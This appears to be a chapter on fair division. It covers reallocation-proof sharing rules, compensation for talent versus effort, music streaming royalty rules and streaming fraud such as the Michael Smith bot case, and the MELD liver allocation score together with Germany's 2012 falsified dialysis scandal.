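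A court can't use a single rule both to guarantee honest claims and to deter creditors from merging or splitting them. Among rules that treat equals equally, only the proportional rule deters both merging and splitting, and it can't guarantee honest claims once proof costs anything. TAL-1/*N* guarantees honest claims over the widest range of proof costs, but it can reward creditors for merging. If Ketura and Hagar pooled their claims against the estate of 300, they would count as one creditor with a claim of 300, equal to Sara's, and their joint award would rise from 116⅔ to 150.

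## A joint pot divided by contribution and need

A court that divides a bankrupt estate considers one attribute of each creditor. Cooperatives, families and federations often want to consider at least two, such as each member's contribution and need.

Suppose Mira, Omar and Petra run a workshop and have 120 to share at the end of a season. Mira worked six weeks, Omar three and Petra one. Counting themselves, Mira supports one person, Omar two and Petra three. They decide to spend half the pot on work and half on need. The work budget of 60 covers ten weeks, so it pays 6 per week. The need budget of 60 covers six people, so it pays 10 per person.

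| | Weeks worked | People supported | For work | For need | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 6 | 1 | 36 | 10 | 46 |
| Omar | 3 | 2 | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| Petra | 1 | 3 | 6 | 30 | 36 |

### Moving weeks on the timesheet

If Mira keeps the timesheet, she could credit two of her weeks to Petra. Mira's share would fall from 46 to 34, and Petra's would rise from 36 to 48. Together they would still get 82, so they would have no gain to split, and Omar would still get 38.

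The same trick can work under a rule that combines the two attributes. Suppose the workshop wants to favor people who work hard while supporting a large household, so it multiplies weeks by people supported and divides the pot in proportion to the result. Mira, Omar and Petra score 6, 6 and 3, and receive 48, 48 and 24. If Mira credits two of her weeks to Petra, the scores become 4, 6 and 9, and the shares become about 25.3, 37.9 and 56.8. Mira and Petra's joint share rises from 72 to about 82.1, and Omar loses about 10.1 even though his weeks and household size are unchanged.

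A rule is reallocation-proof if no group can change its joint share by transferring attributes among its members. The previous section showed that this property leads to the proportional rule when claims are the only attribute. Ju and colleagues also worked out what it requires when a rule counts several. Their theorem applies to groups of three or more and assumes that the rule

- pays out the whole pot,
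- gives nothing to a member who has none of any attribute,
- never gives anyone a negative share, and
- never lets two members change their joint share by transferring attributes between them.

Any such rule must cut the pot into one budget per attribute and divide each budget proportionally. If *a*ᵢₖ is member *i*'s amount of attribute *k* and *A*ₖ is the group's total, the share is

*x*ᵢ = *E* × (*W*₁ × *a*ᵢ₁/*A*₁ + *W*₂ × *a*ᵢ₂/*A*₂ + …),

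where *E* is the pot and the weights *W*ₖ are zero or more and add up to 1. The weights may change with the size of the pot and the total of each attribute, but not with how the members divide those totals among themselves. The rule then also resists transfers within larger groups, and swaps in which, say, Mira takes over one of Petra's dependants on paper in return for some weeks.

### Why the budgets have to be separate

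The proof holds the pot and the totals fixed and determines how much of the pot can go to a bundle of attributes, such as six weeks and one person.

If Mira holds a bundle of attributes and Petra holds none, Petra gets nothing, so Mira's share is also their joint share. Handing the whole bundle to Petra cannot change that joint share, so whoever holds the bundle gets the same amount. That amount also doesn't depend on how the other members divide the remaining attributes, because rearranging them cannot change those members' joint share, and the rule distributes the whole pot.

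Suppose Mira holds one bundle and Omar another. Together they must get what Mira would get if she held both, so the earnings of bundles add up. Six weeks of work with one person to support must therefore earn the same as six weeks with no one to support plus one person with no weeks of work. This is why the budgets have to be separate. The multiplication rule breaks the requirement that earnings add up, because six weeks with no one to support and one person with no weeks of work each score zero, but together they earn Mira 48.

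Within a single attribute, adding up means that two weeks of work earn twice as much as one, and half a week earns half as much. Because shares can't be negative, the same scaling holds for every other amount of work, so the work budget is divided in proportion to weeks worked.

The theorem needs a third member because, when there are only two, they always get the whole pot between them. Transfers between them then can't change their joint share, so every rule meets the condition.

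### What happens without each condition

If the rule can give something to people with no attributes, it can also include fixed payments. The workshop could divide a third of the pot equally, a third by work and a third by need, and transfers would still produce no gain. It could also pay a founder an extra fixed sum, because nobody can transfer founder status.

If shares can be negative, weights can be too. With a weight of 150% on work and −50% on need, each week worked would add 18 to a person's share and each person they support would subtract 10. Mira would get 98, Omar would get 34, and Petra would have to pay 12 into the pot.

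Ju and colleagues also apply the result to taxes, treating everyone's combined income as the pot. Suppose there are at least three people, no one's income after tax is negative, and no one can gain by giving income away. Then the only reallocation-proof way to redistribute is a flat tax rate with a fixed payment to each person. Under a progressive tax, people can gain by shifting income to someone in a lower bracket. If the rate is 20% up to 50 and 40% above that, two people earning 80 and 20 pay 26 in total, but only 20 if they report 50 each.

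These guarantees cover only transfers that leave the totals unchanged. If Petra falsely reports a second week of work, the total rises to eleven weeks and her payment for work rises from 6 to 10.9.

### Setting the weights

The theorem does not determine the weights. The shares are 72, 36 and 12 if the workshop counts only work, and 20, 40 and 60 if it counts only need. Both rules resist transfers as well as the half-and-half rule does, so the members need some other reason to choose one. They could vote on the weights, but Omar and Petra both do best when only need counts, and they would outvote Mira.

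Sometimes a legal or moral priority determines the size of each budget. Ju and colleagues consider a bankruptcy in which claims based on bonds come before claims based on stocks. If the estate is 100, the bonds total 60 and the stocks total 80, the bond budget must be 60 and the stock budget 40. The workshop could similarly pay 15 for each person supported before paying anything for work. That would use 90 of the pot and leave 3 for each week of work, so Mira would get 33, Omar 39 and Petra 48.

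India shares central taxes among its states using one budget per attribute. *Report Summary* (2026), by the independent Indian research group PRS, sets out the formula that the Finance Commission recommended for 2026–31. States get 41% of the divisible pool of taxes. The formula allocates 42.5% of that according to income distance, which measures how far a state's income per person falls below the average of the three richest large states. It allocates another 17.5% according to population, and 10% each according to area, forest, slow population growth and contribution to GDP.

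A new commission revisits the weights every five years. The previous formula gave income distance a weight of 45% and contribution to GDP none, although it gave 2.5% to tax and fiscal effort. Chakraborty (2026) describes the change as "a notable tilt towards efficiency". The new formula measures population by the 2011 census and population growth from 1971 to 2011, so no state can now improve its score on either by changing its behavior.

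The GDP budget, however, divides the money in proportion to the square root of each state's output, which favors smaller economies. A state that produces nine times as much as another gets only three times as much from this budget. Because shares aren't proportional to output itself, the theorem's guarantee fails. If states producing 9 and 1 could each report 5, their joint share would rise, because the sum of their square roots would go from 4 to about 4.47. The practical risk is probably small, since moving a state's output on paper is much harder than editing a timesheet.

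### When a disadvantage changes what work earns

Supporting three people doesn't change how much Petra produces in a week, but many other disadvantages, such as illness or poor schooling, do reduce how much a person produces. This makes it harder to compensate for the disadvantage and reward the work separately.

Economists who study this problem call everything people are responsible for "effort" and everything else "talent". Each person's income before tax depends on both. The aim is to remove inequalities due to talent and keep those due to effort. *A liberal egalitarian paradox* (Cappelen and Tungodden, 2006) reports a survey of 1,062 people in Norway in which both goals were popular. 88% agreed that people who make the same effort at work should have the same income, and 87% accepted inequalities that result from personal choices. Only 12% wanted to distribute income according to need.

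Bossert and Fleurbaey (1996), in *Redistribution and compensation*, studied two principles that express these goals:

- Equal income for equal effort: people who make the same effort have the same income after tax.
- Equal transfers for equal talent: people with the same talent pay the same tax or receive the same subsidy.

The second principle stops the tax from interfering with the rewards for effort. If two equally talented people pay the same tax, the one who works harder keeps everything the extra work earns.

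The two principles often conflict. Tungodden (2001), in *Responsibility and Redistribution*, uses these incomes before tax:

| | High effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| High talent | 100 | 20 |
| Low talent | 70 | 0 |

Suppose there is one person in each cell. Equal transfers for equal talent requires that both talented people receive the same transfer *s* and both less talented people receive the same transfer *t*, either of which can be negative. Equal income for the two hard workers requires 100 + *s* = 70 + *t*, so *t* must exceed *s* by 30. Equal income for the other two requires 20 + *s* = 0 + *t*, so *t* must exceed *s* by 20, and no pair of transfers can meet both requirements.

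If the less talented hard worker earned 80 instead of 70, the gap between the more and less talented would be 20 at both levels of effort. Taxing each talented person 10 and giving 10 to each less talented person would then leave the hard workers with 90 each and the others with 10 each. *Compensation and Responsibility* (Fleurbaey and Maniquet, 2006) uses a similar four-person case to prove the general result that the two principles are compatible only if talent and effort add to income separately, so that extra effort earns the same amount whatever a person's talent.

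In Tungodden's example, high effort earns the talented person an extra 80 and the less talented person an extra 70. The dispute is over the 10 difference, which the talented person earned by working but could not have earned without the talent. Tungodden thinks people should be responsible only for the gain they would have made whatever their talent, which here is 70. His critics can reply that two equally talented people differ only in effort, so the harder worker should keep all 80.

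A system that compensates fully for disadvantages and accepts some interference with rewards is not always fair, as an example from Fleurbaey and Maniquet shows. Suppose a poor background lowers people's welfare by two units, and each unit of money adds three units of welfare for hard workers but only one for others. Full compensation then takes two units of money for someone who makes little effort, but only ⅔ of a unit for someone who works hard. The hard worker gets less for the same disadvantage because each unit of money raises her welfare more.

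### Two compromises

Bossert and Fleurbaey analyze two families of rules that each keep one of the principles in full and part of the other.

An egalitarian-equivalent rule chooses a reference talent. It gives everyone what a person with that talent would have earned by making the same effort, then shares any surplus or deficit equally:

income after tax = earnings at the reference talent and own effort + an equal share of what is left.

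A conditionally egalitarian rule chooses a reference effort. It sets the transfers that would make everyone's income equal if they all made that effort, and then applies those transfers whatever effort people actually make:

transfer = average earnings at the reference effort − earnings at own talent and the reference effort.

The table applies both rules to the same four people. Their earnings add up to 190, so each column also adds up to 190.

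| Talent, effort | Before tax | Egalitarian-equivalent, low talent | Egalitarian-equivalent, high talent | Conditionally egalitarian, low effort | Conditionally egalitarian, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | 100 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 90 | 85 |
| High, low | 20 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Low, high | 70 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 80 | 85 |
| Low, low | 0 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 15 |

Both egalitarian-equivalent rules give equal income for equal effort, but they give equal transfers only to people with the reference talent. When the reference is low talent, both less talented people receive 12.5, but the talented hard worker pays 17.5 and the other talented person pays 7.5.

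Both conditionally egalitarian rules give equal transfers for equal talent, but they equalize incomes only at the reference effort. When the reference is low effort, the talented hard worker ends up with 90 and the less talented hard worker with 80. When the reference is high effort, the tax overcompensates for low talent among people who make little effort, leaving the talented one with 5 and the less talented one with 15.

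The egalitarian-equivalent rules also share equally any change in earnings that comes from a change in talent. Suppose training raises the less talented hard worker's earnings from 70 to 100. If the reference talent stays the same, everyone's income, including hers, rises by 7.5. Bossert and Fleurbaey showed that with a fixed reference talent, these are the only rules that share such changes equally and make no transfers when everyone has the reference talent.

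Choosing a reference is another ethical judgment, like choosing the workshop's weights. An organizer can avoid choosing just one by using each person's talent or effort as the reference in turn and averaging the results. In the example, the averaged egalitarian-equivalent rule gives hard workers 85 and the others 10. The averaged conditionally egalitarian rule taxes each talented person 12.5 and pays each less talented person 12.5.

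The rules also require estimates of what people would have earned with a different talent or effort, because nobody observes those earnings directly. Fleurbaey and Maniquet describe versions that use only actual incomes. One gives each person the average income of people who made the same effort. The other gives each person a transfer equal to the overall average income minus the average income of their talent group. For these four people, both versions give the same results as the averaged rules.

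Even these versions require someone to classify people by effort and talent, which are much harder to check than weeks on a timesheet. A conditionally egalitarian transfer depends on talent, so people would try to appear less talented. In the example, a talented person who passes as less talented gains 15 if the reference is low effort and 22.5 if it is high effort. Under an egalitarian-equivalent rule, income depends on effort and on a sum that is the same for everyone, so people would instead try to appear harder-working.

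Tungodden chooses the reference talent by weakening the principle of reward. The weaker version requires only that a person who works harder keep at least the smallest amount that anyone would gain from the same extra effort, and no more than the actual gain. Combined with equal income for equal effort, this leads to an egalitarian-equivalent rule whose reference is the talent that yields the least from extra effort. In the example, everyone gets 70 for high effort, and the four people share the remaining 50 equally. This works only if the same talent yields the least at every level of effort. If one person gains less from the first extra hour and another gains less from the second, there may be no rule that satisfies both requirements.

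### Rewarding effort even a little

Equal transfers for equal talent is a demanding principle because it lets people keep everything their extra effort earns. Cappelen and Tungodden ask for much less and still find a contradiction. They keep equal income for equal effort and add three conditions:

- The rule never taxes people who don't work, since such a tax would force them to work.
- In at least one situation, the rule gives the harder worker of two equally talented people a higher income.
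- If the rule gives one of two equally talented people a higher income, it continues to do so when other people change their effort.

No rule meets all of these conditions if some people can't earn anything however hard they work. Suppose a rule gives a talented worker more than an equally talented person who doesn't work. Now take two people who can't earn anything, one who works as hard as the talented worker and one who doesn't work. Since the rule must give equal income for equal effort, the one who works must get more than the one who doesn't.

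Then everyone else stops working. There are no earnings to share, and the rule can't tax people who don't work, so there is no money to reward the one person still working. She loses her advantage, which breaks the last condition. The same argument applies when the rule rewards hard work over lighter work, as long as it also can't tax people who work but earn nothing.

Egalitarian-equivalent rules fail because they can tax people who don't work. Suppose the reward for a year's work is 50, and of four people, two work all year but earn nothing and two don't work. The rewards total 100, so each of the four has to pay 25 to fund them. The workers end up with 25 each, and the others owe 25 each although they have no income.

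Dropping any of the conditions has a drawback. If the rule never rewards effort, everyone can have the same income. This is the only rule that meets the other conditions when every talent group includes someone who doesn't work. If equal effort need not bring equal income, the rule can reward effort by not redistributing at all. Cappelen and Tungodden show that no redistribution is the only option if people who don't work must get exactly nothing, the income difference between two equally talented people must never depend on what others do, and every talent group includes someone who doesn't work.

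A third option is to let rewards shrink when there isn't enough money to pay for them. Cappelen and Tungodden mention a version of the egalitarian-equivalent rule that scales everyone's income up or down in proportion. It gives equal income for equal effort and never taxes people who don't work, but the reward disappears when nobody earns anything. That seems a minor drawback, since it is so unlikely that every productive person will stop working. The proof also assumes that taxes don't affect how hard people work, because it is meant to test whether fairness alone can justify rewarding effort.

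The problem is less severe if everyone can earn something. A rule can then guarantee a reward for effort without taxing people who don't work, but the reward can't exceed what the least productive person would gain from the same effort.

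## Royalties from music streaming

A music streaming service charges subscribers a fixed monthly fee for its whole catalogue, keeps about 30% of the money and pays the rest to artists and record labels. Their shares depend on how many streams they get, and most platforms count any play of at least 30 seconds as a stream. The service doesn't need to ask artists how much they value royalties, since they all want more money. The problem is with the attribute used to divide the money, the number of streams, because anyone can open an account and generate them.

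### One pool, or one fee at a time

Suppose two subscribers, Lena and Max, pay 10 each. Lena plays artist A 10 times, and Max plays artist B 90 times. If we ignore the platform's cut for now, the artists have 20 to share.

Pro rata payment pools all the fees and divides them in proportion to total streams:

payment to an artist = all fees × the artist's streams / all streams.

A has 10 of the 100 streams and gets 2, while B gets 18.

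User-centric payment divides each subscriber's fee separately, in proportion to that person's own streams, and then adds up the results:

payment to an artist = the sum over subscribers of fee × the subscriber's streams of that artist / all the subscriber's streams.

Lena's 10 all goes to A and Max's 10 all goes to B, so each artist gets 10.

Under pro rata, 8 of Lena's 10 goes to B, an artist she has never played. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2023), in *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms*, use the same numbers and find the equal split under user-centric payment more reasonable. A defender of pro rata could reply that B was streamed nine times as often as A. Pro rata pays both artists 0.20 per stream, whereas user-centric payment gives A 1 per stream and B 0.11.

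User-centric and pro rata payment both use the budget formula from the workshop example, with one budget per subscriber. User-centric payment makes the budgets equal, while pro rata makes them proportional to how much each subscriber plays. *Streaming problems as (multi-issue) claims problems* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2024) shows that both methods are therefore reallocation-proof, so artists can't gain by crediting streams to one another.

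Switching Spotify to user-centric payment would redistribute nearly €170 million a year, mostly from mainstream to niche genres, according to a 2023 study by Meyn and colleagues that Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero cite. Meyn and colleagues estimated this using data from 3,326 people.

### What each artist adds

Game theorists ask what each group of artists could earn without the others. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero define a group's worth as the total fees paid by subscribers who play only artists in that group. In the example, A and B are worth 10 each on their own and 20 together.

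A third subscriber, Noor, now joins, paying 10 and playing A 5 times and B 35 times. Because Noor plays both artists, A and B are still worth 10 each on their own, but together they are worth 30. The extra 10 depends on both artists, so the game doesn't determine who should get it.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, gives each artist the average amount that he or she adds when the artists join one at a time in random order. With *n* artists and *v* for a group's worth, artist *i* gets

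*φ*ᵢ = (1/*n*!) × the sum over all orders of [*v*(artists before *i*, together with *i*) − *v*(artists before *i*)].

If A joins first, she adds 10. If she joins second, she adds 30 − 10 = 20. Her Shapley value is the average of the two, 15, and B's is also 15.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the rule pays out exactly what the whole group is worth.
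- Symmetry: two members who add the same amount to every group get the same.
- Dummy: a member who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games, each member's payment is the sum of his or her payments in the two.

These axioms make the Shapley value easy to calculate for streaming. The game is the sum of one game per subscriber, in which a group of artists is worth 10 if it includes every artist that subscriber played and 0 otherwise. Artists the subscriber never played add nothing, so they get nothing. The others are interchangeable, so they split the subscriber's fee equally, regardless of how many times the subscriber played each one.

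| | Pro rata | User-centric | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.21 | 11.25 | 15 |
| B | 26.79 | 18.75 | 15 |

*The Shapley index for music streaming platforms* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2024) also considers a more generous measure of a group's worth, which credits the group with every subscriber who played any of its members, but the Shapley value stays the same.

As a payment rule, the equal split has the drawback of ignoring how often a subscriber plays each artist. Noor played B seven times as often as A, but each gets half of her fee. Artists can also exploit the rule. If a subscriber plays one artist 20 times and another 10 times, each gets 5. If the first artist moves 10 of the 20 streams to a second stage name, the subscriber appears to have played three artists, and the first artist's two names collect a total of 6.67.

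### The core

The core is the set of divisions that pay out all the money and give every group at least what it is worth alone, so that no group has a positive complaint, or excess. With only Lena and Max, the core contains one division, which pays each artist 10. Pro rata pays A 2, which leaves her with a complaint of 8.

Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero prove that a division is in the core exactly when it splits each subscriber's fee in some way among the artists that person played. Every group of artists then gets at least the fees of subscribers who play only artists in that group, because those fees can't go to anyone else. User-centric payment and the Shapley value both meet this condition. With Noor included, A can receive anything from 10 to 20 in the core, so the 3.21 A gets under pro rata is still too little.

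How strong A's complaint is depends on whether she could take Lena's fee with her if she left. The rapper Kanye West launched his own streaming service, so leaving is possible, at least for a star. But few subscribers play only one artist, so most artists would be worth little or nothing alone. The core therefore probably matters more for large groups, such as everyone who records in a particular language. The measure also excludes a subscriber who plays the group 99% of the time, although she might well follow it to a new platform.

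A different model of who would leave can favor pro rata. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero cite 2022 work by Alaei and colleagues that found that artists with heavy listeners earn more under pro rata. If one star is extremely popular with heavy listeners, a platform may need pro rata to keep the star, and may not be profitable under user-centric payment.

### Playing one's own track

Suppose Viktor uploads a track, subscribes for 10 and plays it 900 times, while Lena and Max carry on as before. The fees now total 30 and the streams total 1,000, so pro rata pays Viktor 27. His profit of 17 comes from A, whose payment falls from 2 to 0.30, and B, whose payment falls from 18 to 2.70. Under user-centric payment, Viktor gets back his own 10, and his joining does not change what A and B receive.

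If the platform keeps 30%, Viktor gets 18.90 under pro rata payment, still almost twice his fee. Under user-centric payment he gets 7, so he loses 3.

On a large platform, one account barely changes the payment per stream. If 70% of subscription fees go to artists, a fake account makes a profit under pro rata once it plays more than 10/7, or about 1.4, times as much as the average subscriber. Better detection can keep a fake account below that level. *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (2026) models detection as a limit on how many fake streams each account can generate before the platform notices. If the limit is above the break-even level, a fraudster can make more money by adding accounts.

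### The Michael Smith case

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, ran this scheme from 2017 to 2024. He created thousands of fake accounts to stream songs he owned, most of them AI-generated, according to Cowen (2026) in *Music Streaming Fraudster Gets 18 Months in Prison*. Compton (2026), in *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*, reports that he used up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time and collected more than $8 million in royalties.

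Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* that the accounts paid their subscription fees. The scheme worked because pro rata division returned more in royalties than the accounts cost. Smith also had hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs, so he could spread the plays widely enough that no single track stood out.

His bots generated 80.9 million streams in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). Spread over 10,000 accounts, that would be about 8,100 streams each, or 270 a day.

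Prosecutors charged Smith in September 2024. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud on March 19, 2026, and a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison on October 6, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). The department describes the case as its first criminal prosecution for AI-assisted streaming fraud. Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that prosecutors had wanted a sentence closer to four years.

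### Making fake accounts unprofitable

Ghosh and colleagues ask which payment rules would make such a scheme unprofitable without anyone having to detect it. They define three kinds of resistance:

- Fraud-proofness: adding fake subscribers never raises the income of any group of artists by more than the fees those subscribers pay.
- Bribery-proofness: changing what existing subscribers play never raises any group's income by more than those subscribers' fees.
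- Sybil-proofness: artists can't gain by splitting into several names or merging into one.

Pro rata is Sybil-proof but neither fraud-proof nor bribery-proof. User-centric payment is all three. Any rule that divides each subscriber's fee using only that subscriber's own plays is fraud-proof and bribery-proof, because no account can direct more than its own fee. This includes the Shapley value, but it isn't Sybil-proof, as the example of the second stage name showed.

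Under pro rata, platforms have to rely on catching fraudsters. Ghosh and colleagues prove that finding the small group of artists who profit most from suspicious accounts is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This result concerns the worst case and uses only stream counts. Platforms also look at locations and listening patterns, which can make real cases much easier.

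Preventing fraud limits how equally a rule can pay artists. Ghosh and colleagues show that a rule can't be fraud-proof or bribery-proof if it caps the highest pay per stream at any fixed multiple of the lowest. Under such a rule, a fake account with enough plays would generate more in royalties than its subscription fee.

ScaledUserProp is a proposed compromise that pays artists the same amount for every stream until a subscriber's whole fee has been paid out. If that subscriber streams more, the fee is split among all their streams, so each one earns less. The platform takes its cut from what is left of the lighter listeners' fees. The table shows the results for Lena, Max and Viktor when the platform keeps 9 of the 30 in fees.

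| | Pro rata | User-centric | ScaledUserProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21 | 7 | 1.10 |
| B | 1.89 | 7 | 9.90 |
| Viktor | 18.90 | 7 | 10 |

Viktor breaks even under ScaledUserProp, so he has no financial reason to commit fraud. But the platform takes 8.90 of Lena's fee and only 0.10 of Max's, and A gets far less than under user-centric payment. In listening records covering about 583,000 people and 27 billion plays, ScaledUserProp produced smaller differences in pay per stream than the other fraud-proof rules, especially when the platform kept a sizeable cut. Whether that makes it fairer depends on whether equal pay per stream is the right goal.

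### How platforms pay

Most major platforms still start from pro rata and add conditions, but SoundCloud moved to user-centric payment in 2021. *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2025) examines the changes that Spotify and Deezer announced in 2023.

Spotify pays no royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams, charges for fraudulent streams and treats noise recordings differently from music. The threshold can give an artist good reason to complain. Suppose two subscribers play only one artist, 400 times each. Her 800 streams earn her nothing, even though she brings in both subscribers' fees and both may leave if she does. The threshold makes it harder to profit from spreading fake plays across a huge catalogue, but Smith's 80.9 million monthly streams could have been enough to get about 80,000 tracks past it.

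Deezer calls its model "artist-centric". It gives a double boost to artists who get more than 1,000 streams a month from at least 500 listeners, gives priority to music that people actively choose, and counts at most 1,000 streams per user. The cap wouldn't affect Viktor, who stops at 900. But if each of Smith's accounts played 8,100 tracks a month, only about an eighth of those plays would have counted. A fake account can still make a profit as long as the cap is more than 1.4 times what the average subscriber plays.

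Deezer also tries to identify AI-generated music. Such tracks made up more than half of its new daily uploads by July 2026, according to Europa Press' *La música generada con IA supera ya el 50%* (2026). That was about 90,000 tracks a day, but they accounted for only 1–3% of streams, as PCWPlus reported in *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. Deezer estimated that up to 85% of streams of AI-generated tracks were fraudulent in 2025, and it excluded the fraudulent streams from royalties. It has now started to delete AI-generated tracks that people use for fraud or that nobody has played for six months. By October, Deezer had detected more than 42 million AI-generated tracks and excluded them from its recommendations, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

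### Choosing by axioms

Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero ask which general principles lead to each rule, rather than arguing from examples. They start with two that both main methods satisfy. Homogeneity requires that if every subscriber plays one artist twice as often as another, the first artist's score is twice the second's. Additivity requires that an artist's score for two groups of subscribers together equal the sum of the artist's scores for each group. Many rules satisfy both principles, but only pro rata also counts every stream the same, and only user-centric payment also counts every subscriber the same.

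No additive rule that ignores unplayed artists can both count every stream the same and give every subscriber the same influence. Suppose one subscriber plays artist A once, and another plays artists A and B once each. If every stream counts the same, the second subscriber has twice as much influence as the first.

| | Pro rata | User-centric | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every stream counts the same | Yes | No | No |
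| Every subscriber counts the same | No | Yes | Yes |
| Homogeneity | Yes | Yes | No |
| A group gets at least the fees of people who play only its members | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fake accounts never earn more than their fees | No | Yes | Yes |
| Artists can't gain by splitting or merging names | Yes | Yes | No |
| More total streams never mean less pay, if other artists' totals stay the same | Yes | No | No |

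The last row comes from *Monotonicity in streaming problems* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2026), which is more favorable to pro rata than their earlier work. Suppose an artist gets 10 streams from a subscriber who also plays someone else 10 times. User-centric payment gives the artist 5. If the artist instead gets 30 streams from a subscriber who plays someone else 70 times, the payment falls to 3, even though the artist has three times as many streams.

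That paper tests five such conditions. Pro rata meets all of them and user-centric payment meets only one, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because the tests apply to an artist's stream count under pro rata and to the money under user-centric payment. Suppose a single subscriber plays two artists 5 times each, and then plays them 10 and 90 times. The first artist's streams double, but under user-centric payment the artist's share of the subscriber's money falls from half to a tenth. The paper counts this as a failure of user-centric payment only, although pro rata pays the same amounts when there is one subscriber. Paying every artist equally, however often they are streamed, also meets all five conditions, so meeting them is not enough to make a rule good.

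Additivity has a similar catch, because under pro rata the stream counts add up across countries but the payments don't. If Lena and Max lived in different countries and the platform divided each country's fees separately, pro rata would pay A and B 10 each instead of 2 and 18.

### What user-centric payment doesn't prevent

User-centric payment makes fake accounts unprofitable only if the fraudster pays for them. Someone who breaks into other people's accounts pays no fees and so profits from any royalty. The method still limits the damage to one fee per account, but it makes some accounts more attractive to steal. If a thief adds 10 plays of his own track to Lena's account, he gets half of her fee, or 5. The same 10 plays on Max's account would earn him only 1. Under pro rata he would get 1.82 either way. The best target under user-centric payment is an account whose owner still pays but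 has stopped listening, because a single play would earn the thief the whole fee.

Free accounts funded by advertising raise a similar problem, since a fake listener pays nothing for them either. Ghosh and colleagues leave these accounts for future work. They also set aside fake artists whose music real people play. If half of a subscriber's streams are AI-generated background music, its uploader gets half of the artists' share of her fee, and no rule based only on stream counts can account for whether she chose it.

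Real artists can also increase their stream counts without breaking any rules. Suppose a fan pays a fee of 10 and listens to two artists for 12 minutes each. If both release four-minute songs, each gets three streams and a payment of 5. If one of them switches to three-minute songs, the same 12 minutes produce four streams, and her payment rises to 5.71.

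## Donor organs ranked by medical urgency

Surgeons cannot split a donor heart and only occasionally split a liver, so an allocation system has to rank the people waiting for one. Asking patients how much they want an organ would achieve little, since many will die without one. In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) ranks patients by medical facts that their own hospitals report.

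Medical facts can measure a patient's need, meaning how soon they are likely to die without a transplant, or expected benefit, meaning how well they are likely to do with one. The two can conflict, because the sickest patients may also be the least likely to survive the operation. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) ranks liver patients mainly by need. For lungs, it gives separate points for expected survival on the waiting list and expected outcome after the transplant, according to *Policies*, a list of the current rules from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees OPTN.

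### A liver score from blood tests

The liver score, MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), runs from 6 to 40. OPTN uses it to rank adults and adolescents by their risk of dying within 90 days on the waiting list. OPTN has used some version of MELD since 2002, and the current one, MELD 3.0, took effect on July 13, 2023.

MELD 3.0 uses five blood tests. Bilirubin measures liver damage, creatinine measures kidney function, and INR measures how long blood takes to clot, as Medical Xpress (2022) explains. The other two are sodium and albumin, a protein that the liver makes. Writing *B*, *C*, *R*, *S* and *A* for the five results, in that order, RadAtHand's *MELD 3.0 Calculator* sets out the formula for adults:

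MELD 3.0 = 6 + 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 ln *B* + 0.82 (137 − *S*) − 0.24 (137 − *S*) ln *B* + 9.09 ln *R* + 11.14 ln *C* + 1.85 (3.5 − *A*) − 1.83 (3.5 − *A*) ln *C*

Suppose Dana has a bilirubin of 4.0, an INR of 1.8, a creatinine of 1.2, a sodium of 132 and an albumin of 2.5.

| Part of the formula | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 6.00 |
| Female | 1.33 |
| Bilirubin | 6.32 |
| Sodium | 4.10 |
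| Sodium and bilirubin together | −1.66 |
| INR | 5.34 |
| Creatinine | 2.03 |
| Albumin | 1.85 |
| Albumin and creatinine together | −0.33 |
| Total | 24.98 |

Her score is 25. The 1.33 points for women help correct a bias in earlier versions of the score. Women usually have less muscle than men and so produce less creatinine, which made their kidneys look healthier than they were.

The formula limits how much creatinine, sodium and albumin can affect the score. It treats any creatinine above 3.0 as 3.0 and assigns 3.0 to every patient on dialysis, according to RxToDose's *MELD Score Calculator*. If Dana were on dialysis, her score would rise from 25 to 34. RxToDose gives rough three-month death rates of 20% for scores in the twenties and 53% for scores in the thirties.

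Blood tests miss some dangers, such as a tumor that may soon grow too large for a transplant to help. Patients with such conditions can get an exception score instead. HRSA's *Updated Median MELD at Transplant Scores in Effect March 25* (2026) explains that for most of them, this score depends on the median MELD score of people who received transplants around the donor hospital. Their doctors therefore can't choose the score freely.

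### False dialysis reports in Germany

In 2012 it emerged that doctors in Germany had moved liver patients up the waiting list by reporting dialysis that never took place. The first widely known case involved a surgeon at the university hospital in Göttingen. Germany used an older version of MELD, in which dialysis counted as a creatinine of 4.0, so a false report could give a patient more points than Dana would gain.

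Auditors then checked the files of all 24 German liver transplant programs. In 2013 they reported serious and systematic violations at four of them, in Göttingen, Leipzig, Munich and Münster. Dialysis leaves treatment records, so auditors can check a hospital's reports of dialysis against those records.

A court in Göttingen acquitted the surgeon in 2015, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittal in 2017, because falsifying the data had not been a specific crime at the time and prosecutors could not establish that he had intended to kill or injure the patients he pushed down the list. Parliament made such falsification a crime in 2013. The number of organ donors in Germany fell from 1,200 in 2011 to 876 in 2013, although the decline had begun before the scandal.

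### Six tiers for donor hearts

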